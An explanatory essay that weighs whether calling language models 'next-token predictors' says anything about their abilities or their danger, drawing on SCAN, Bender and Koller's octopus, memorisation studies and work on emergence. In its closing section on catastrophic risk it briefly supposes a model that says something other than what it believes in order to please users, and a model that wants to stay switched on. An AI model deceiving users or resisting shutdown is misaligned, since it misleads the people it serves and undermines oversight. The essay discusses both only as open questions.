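Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers in 2026 and found that, near the critical size, networks of the same design either learned their task or failed. The description "just next-token prediction" fits both groups, so it doesn't distinguish the networks that learned from those that failed.

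Anthropic's 2026 study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku provides positive evidence of a small ability in a commercial model and of how the model uses it. Neither experiment is evidence that any model can do scientific research.

Evidence from behaviour alone has a known weakness. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that answers every question correctly because a very large team wrote out all the answers in advance. Most philosophers agree that such a machine wouldn't be intelligent. Millière and Buckner propose treating "it's only a Blockhead" as the starting hypothesis and asking what evidence would refute it.

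Counting refutes the strictest version of the claim, that a model stores a separate answer for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. The largest models that Millière and Buckner consider have around 10¹² weights, too few to store an answer for each. But people ask common questions rather than typing random tokens, and a model could answer many of those questions from memory.

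Researchers avoid this by building tests whose answers can't be in the training data. One, called SCAN, uses a small artificial language in which "jump twice" means the actions JUMP JUMP. The network trains on some commands and then must carry out new combinations of the same words. Philosophers had argued since the 1980s that neural networks could not account for this kind of recombination. At first networks did much worse on the new combinations, which seemed to support the philosophers. Later, many transformers got good to perfect scores. Some needed changes to their design or extra training data, but in 2023 Lake and Baroni found that a standard transformer could recombine words systematically after training on a stream of different artificial tasks.

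The evidence here changed because the critics had said precisely what networks couldn't do. Millière and Buckner point out that this evidence also has a limit. A model like GPT-4 is trained on a large part of the internet, so it is nearly impossible to be sure that the pattern wasn't in its training data.

### Objections that name a specific lack

Anderson's argument doesn't refute critics who specify what AI lacks and give a reason to think so. Hussain and colleagues therefore exempt two groups of critics from their rebuttal. The first group has measured particular failures, such as the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. The second has a theory of what understanding requires. As an example of the second, they cite the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who in 2020 distinguished the form of language from its meaning.

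The "stochastic parrots" paper that Bender and her co-authors published a year later also made a broader argument than the phrase suggests. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, describes the phrase in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) as shorthand for a broad critique of the size of the models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text that reads as if a person wrote it. The claim that models stitch together linguistic form without reference to meaning was one part of that critique. Lin argues that such phrases become "folk theories" when people detach them from their original scope and use them to explain everything about a system. Using "stochastic parrots" to reassure people about AI is odd, since the paper that introduced the phrase warned about harm.

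Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text can't connect its words to things, and would therefore fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They imagine two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph while a highly intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. The octopus learns the patterns of their small talk well enough to imitate one of them. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't understand what the catapult is or predict how it works, because it has never encountered anything like it.

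Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reply that contact with the world can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text causes a model's cat-related internal states. You can learn about a storm from a barometer even though neither causes the other, because falling air pressure causes both. They also suggest that a capable enough octopus could infer what sort of world would produce the messages it receives, as scientists infer microscopic causes from the patterns they observe. They admit that there is limited direct evidence that language models do this, and they have no strong view about what the octopus can represent.

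The thought experiment is also persuasive partly because the octopus has so little information to learn from. Two islanders making small talk don't discuss levers and projectiles, but a language model's training text includes physics textbooks.

As a claim about ability, "it has never seen a cat" is true of some AI systems and false of others, so a person who makes it has to say which system they mean. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process images along with text, using essentially the same architecture, and that Google's PaLM-E system connects a language model to a robotic arm that can pick out a bag of potato chips from among other objects. Whether these systems grasp the meaning of "chips" is a separate question about minds.

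Strong evidence supports the objection that models depend on memorised text. Networks can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples, so a perfect score on familiar questions proves little. Lawsuits against OpenAI, including one from The New York Times, document models reproducing substantial parts of copyrighted text word for word.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer with two small networks that learned modular addition and Othello and could handle problems and games held out of their training. These results show that training on prediction can produce a general method, but not that a chatbot used one to answer a particular question. Goldstein and Levinstein somewhat overstate their case when they conclude from such examples that language models "do not simply use shallow heuristics", since the Othello network itself seems to use a great many of them.

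They are more careful elsewhere and list contrary results. For example, GPT-4o and models of similar quality couldn't solve simple variants of the Cheryl's birthday puzzle, in which you work out a date from what each character knows about what the others know.

Hussain and colleagues think that people who raise the memorisation objection often leave out three things: evidence of how much the model relies on memory, a reason why memory is incompatible with thought, and the fact that people also rely on memory in tasks meant to test reasoning. The evidence matters most here. If a model can answer a question only because the answer was in its training text, it will fail when the question changes, and people who depend on it need to know that. Lin suggests checking whether an output matches the training text word for word or nearly so, instead of assuming that it does.

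A claim that AI lacks some ability needs to be testable. Lin quotes the AI policies of SAGE, an academic publisher, and the Association for Psychological Science, which state that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin asks which creative or critical tasks this covers and how reliably a given system does them, which the policies don't specify.

Objections of the specific kind can also go out of date. The failure on Cheryl's birthday was a fact about models of GPT-4o's generation, so anyone who cites it about a later model needs to run the test again. One network couldn't recombine words in SCAN, but later ones could. By contrast, "It's just a next-token predictor" will be as true of the next language model as of the last, whatever that model can do, which is a good reason not to treat it as evidence about its abilities.

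### Capability without intelligence

*Large Language Models and Emergence*, by the Krakauers and Mitchell, is the sharpest recent criticism of claims about AI from people who accept Anderson's argument. They distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, and say that language models show at best emergent capability.

The Krakauers and Mitchell use "intelligence" to mean finding a few compact ideas and using them, with small changes, to solve many different problems. Their example is the inverse square law, under which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists found it in gravity and reused it for electric charge, sound and light. A calculator, by contrast, contains many efficient methods for arithmetic but can't draw an analogy between them or turn one into something new. The Krakauers and Mitchell sum up intelligence as doing "more with less" and think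 that language models do more with more. They argue that endless training towards test scores has produced a vast collection of capabilities, and see little reason to expect intelligence from it.

The Krakauers and Mitchell support this with an experiment on learning. Monkeys and people can learn by trial and error which symbols go together in two different contexts, and as they learn, their brain cells come to represent the context in a particular geometric arrangement. In people, a spoken explanation can produce the same arrangement within minutes. They say nobody has demonstrated this kind of change through instruction in a language model.

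That last claim is open to question. Language models can take on new tasks from a written instruction or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This outwardly resembles the human case, and researchers could look for a matching change in the network's activations. The claim that nothing has pushed language models towards economy would also be too broad if extended to all neural networks. In the network that learned modular addition, weight decay removed the memorised answers and left a compact method. That was a toy problem, however, and a large model might still be a collection of special-purpose tricks.

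If they are right, their view would limit how a model solves problems, and perhaps how well it copes with unfamiliar ones, but not which problems it can solve. They expect many of its capabilities to exceed human ones, as calculators have exceeded human arithmetic for over a century, and they note that any elegant method has a brute-force alternative that does the same job. They also say that nobody knows in advance which tasks language models will manage by getting larger and which would need a change in their internal organisation. Someone can therefore have good reasons to deny that language models are intelligent and still have no grounds for predicting what the models will be unable to do.

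### What follows for catastrophic risk

The argument that a language model can't be dangerous because it only predicts text also relies on the hidden premise that a system whose output is text can't affect much. Lin explains why this fails for many current products, in which a program treats the model's output as a command, for instance to search a database or run code, and puts the result into the next prompt. The whole loop can make decisions and act on them, although each call to the model still only predicts the next token. How much harm the loop could do depends on which commands the program will carry out, and the phrase "next-token predictor" doesn't cover that.

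Many warnings about AI concern systems that pursue their own goals, so it also matters whether language models have goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive. Coding agents can break a large task into parts, test their work and change the plan when something fails, and this behaviour is easiest to describe in terms of goals and beliefs. But a user sets the goal, each session starts afresh, and slightly rewording a request can change the behaviour a lot.

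That instability could mean either that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own short-lived goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the different outputs. In the second case, which is more worrying, what a model says could differ from what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest testing how a model's strategy in a game changes when researchers vary the prompt. But even a model without stable goals could do harm, because a person with bad intentions can supply a goal.

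Nobody can infer a model's goals from its training objective alone. Alexander mentions the monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction. Someone who knew only that objective would never have predicted monks. So "it was trained to predict text, so all it wants is to predict text" is a bad argument, and so is "it was trained to succeed at tasks, so it will want to stay switched on". Either conclusion might be true of some system, but showing that would take further evidence.

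People who are alarmed about AI sometimes make the same mistake as those who dismiss it. They argue that large models will be dangerous because abilities emerge in them that nobody can foresee. This assumes that unforeseen properties are harmful. Superconductivity was unforeseen, and hospitals use it in MRI scanners. It is correct that nobody can rule out a dangerous ability from a model's basic description, but that doesn't establish how likely such an ability is.

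A rule of probability makes the problem with both arguments clear. When you learn that some description fits a model, your odds that the model is dangerous should change like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance the description fits a dangerous model) / (chance it fits a harmless one)

Every language model is a next-token predictor, whether or not it can carry out a given attack, so that description doesn't change the odds that it can. Neither does "its abilities emerged from scale", if people say that of every large model. A test result can change the odds. Suppose a model capable of the attack passes a certain test 80 per cent of the time, and an incapable one passes 5 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 16, so odds of 1 to 20 become 4 to 5. A fail multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, so they drop to 1 to 95.

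The description "next-token predictor" can be informative when comparing language models with other kinds of AI. Someone could argue that a system trained purely to predict text is not rewarded for influencing the world, whereas reinforcement learning rewards results. That is a proper argument because it is based on a mechanism. It would apply to a base model, but most chatbots have also been trained with reinforcement learning.

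The basic description therefore supports neither confident reassurance nor confident alarm, and people who relied on it alone should become less certain. Arguments on other grounds, such as those based on the Rand study of how hard it would be to kill everyone with nuclear weapons or pathogens, are unaffected. How much caution the remaining uncertainty justifies depends on how bad the outcome would be and what people would give up by taking precautions, and Anderson's article has no bearing on either.

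Anderson thought that studying a finished system and working back to its parts could be fruitful, even where working from the parts to the whole was nearly impossible. He gave the example of Brian Josephson, who predicted a new effect in superconductors and, in Anderson's opinion, probably would not have done so without understanding their broken symmetry. The equivalent for AI is to test trained models and examine how they work inside.
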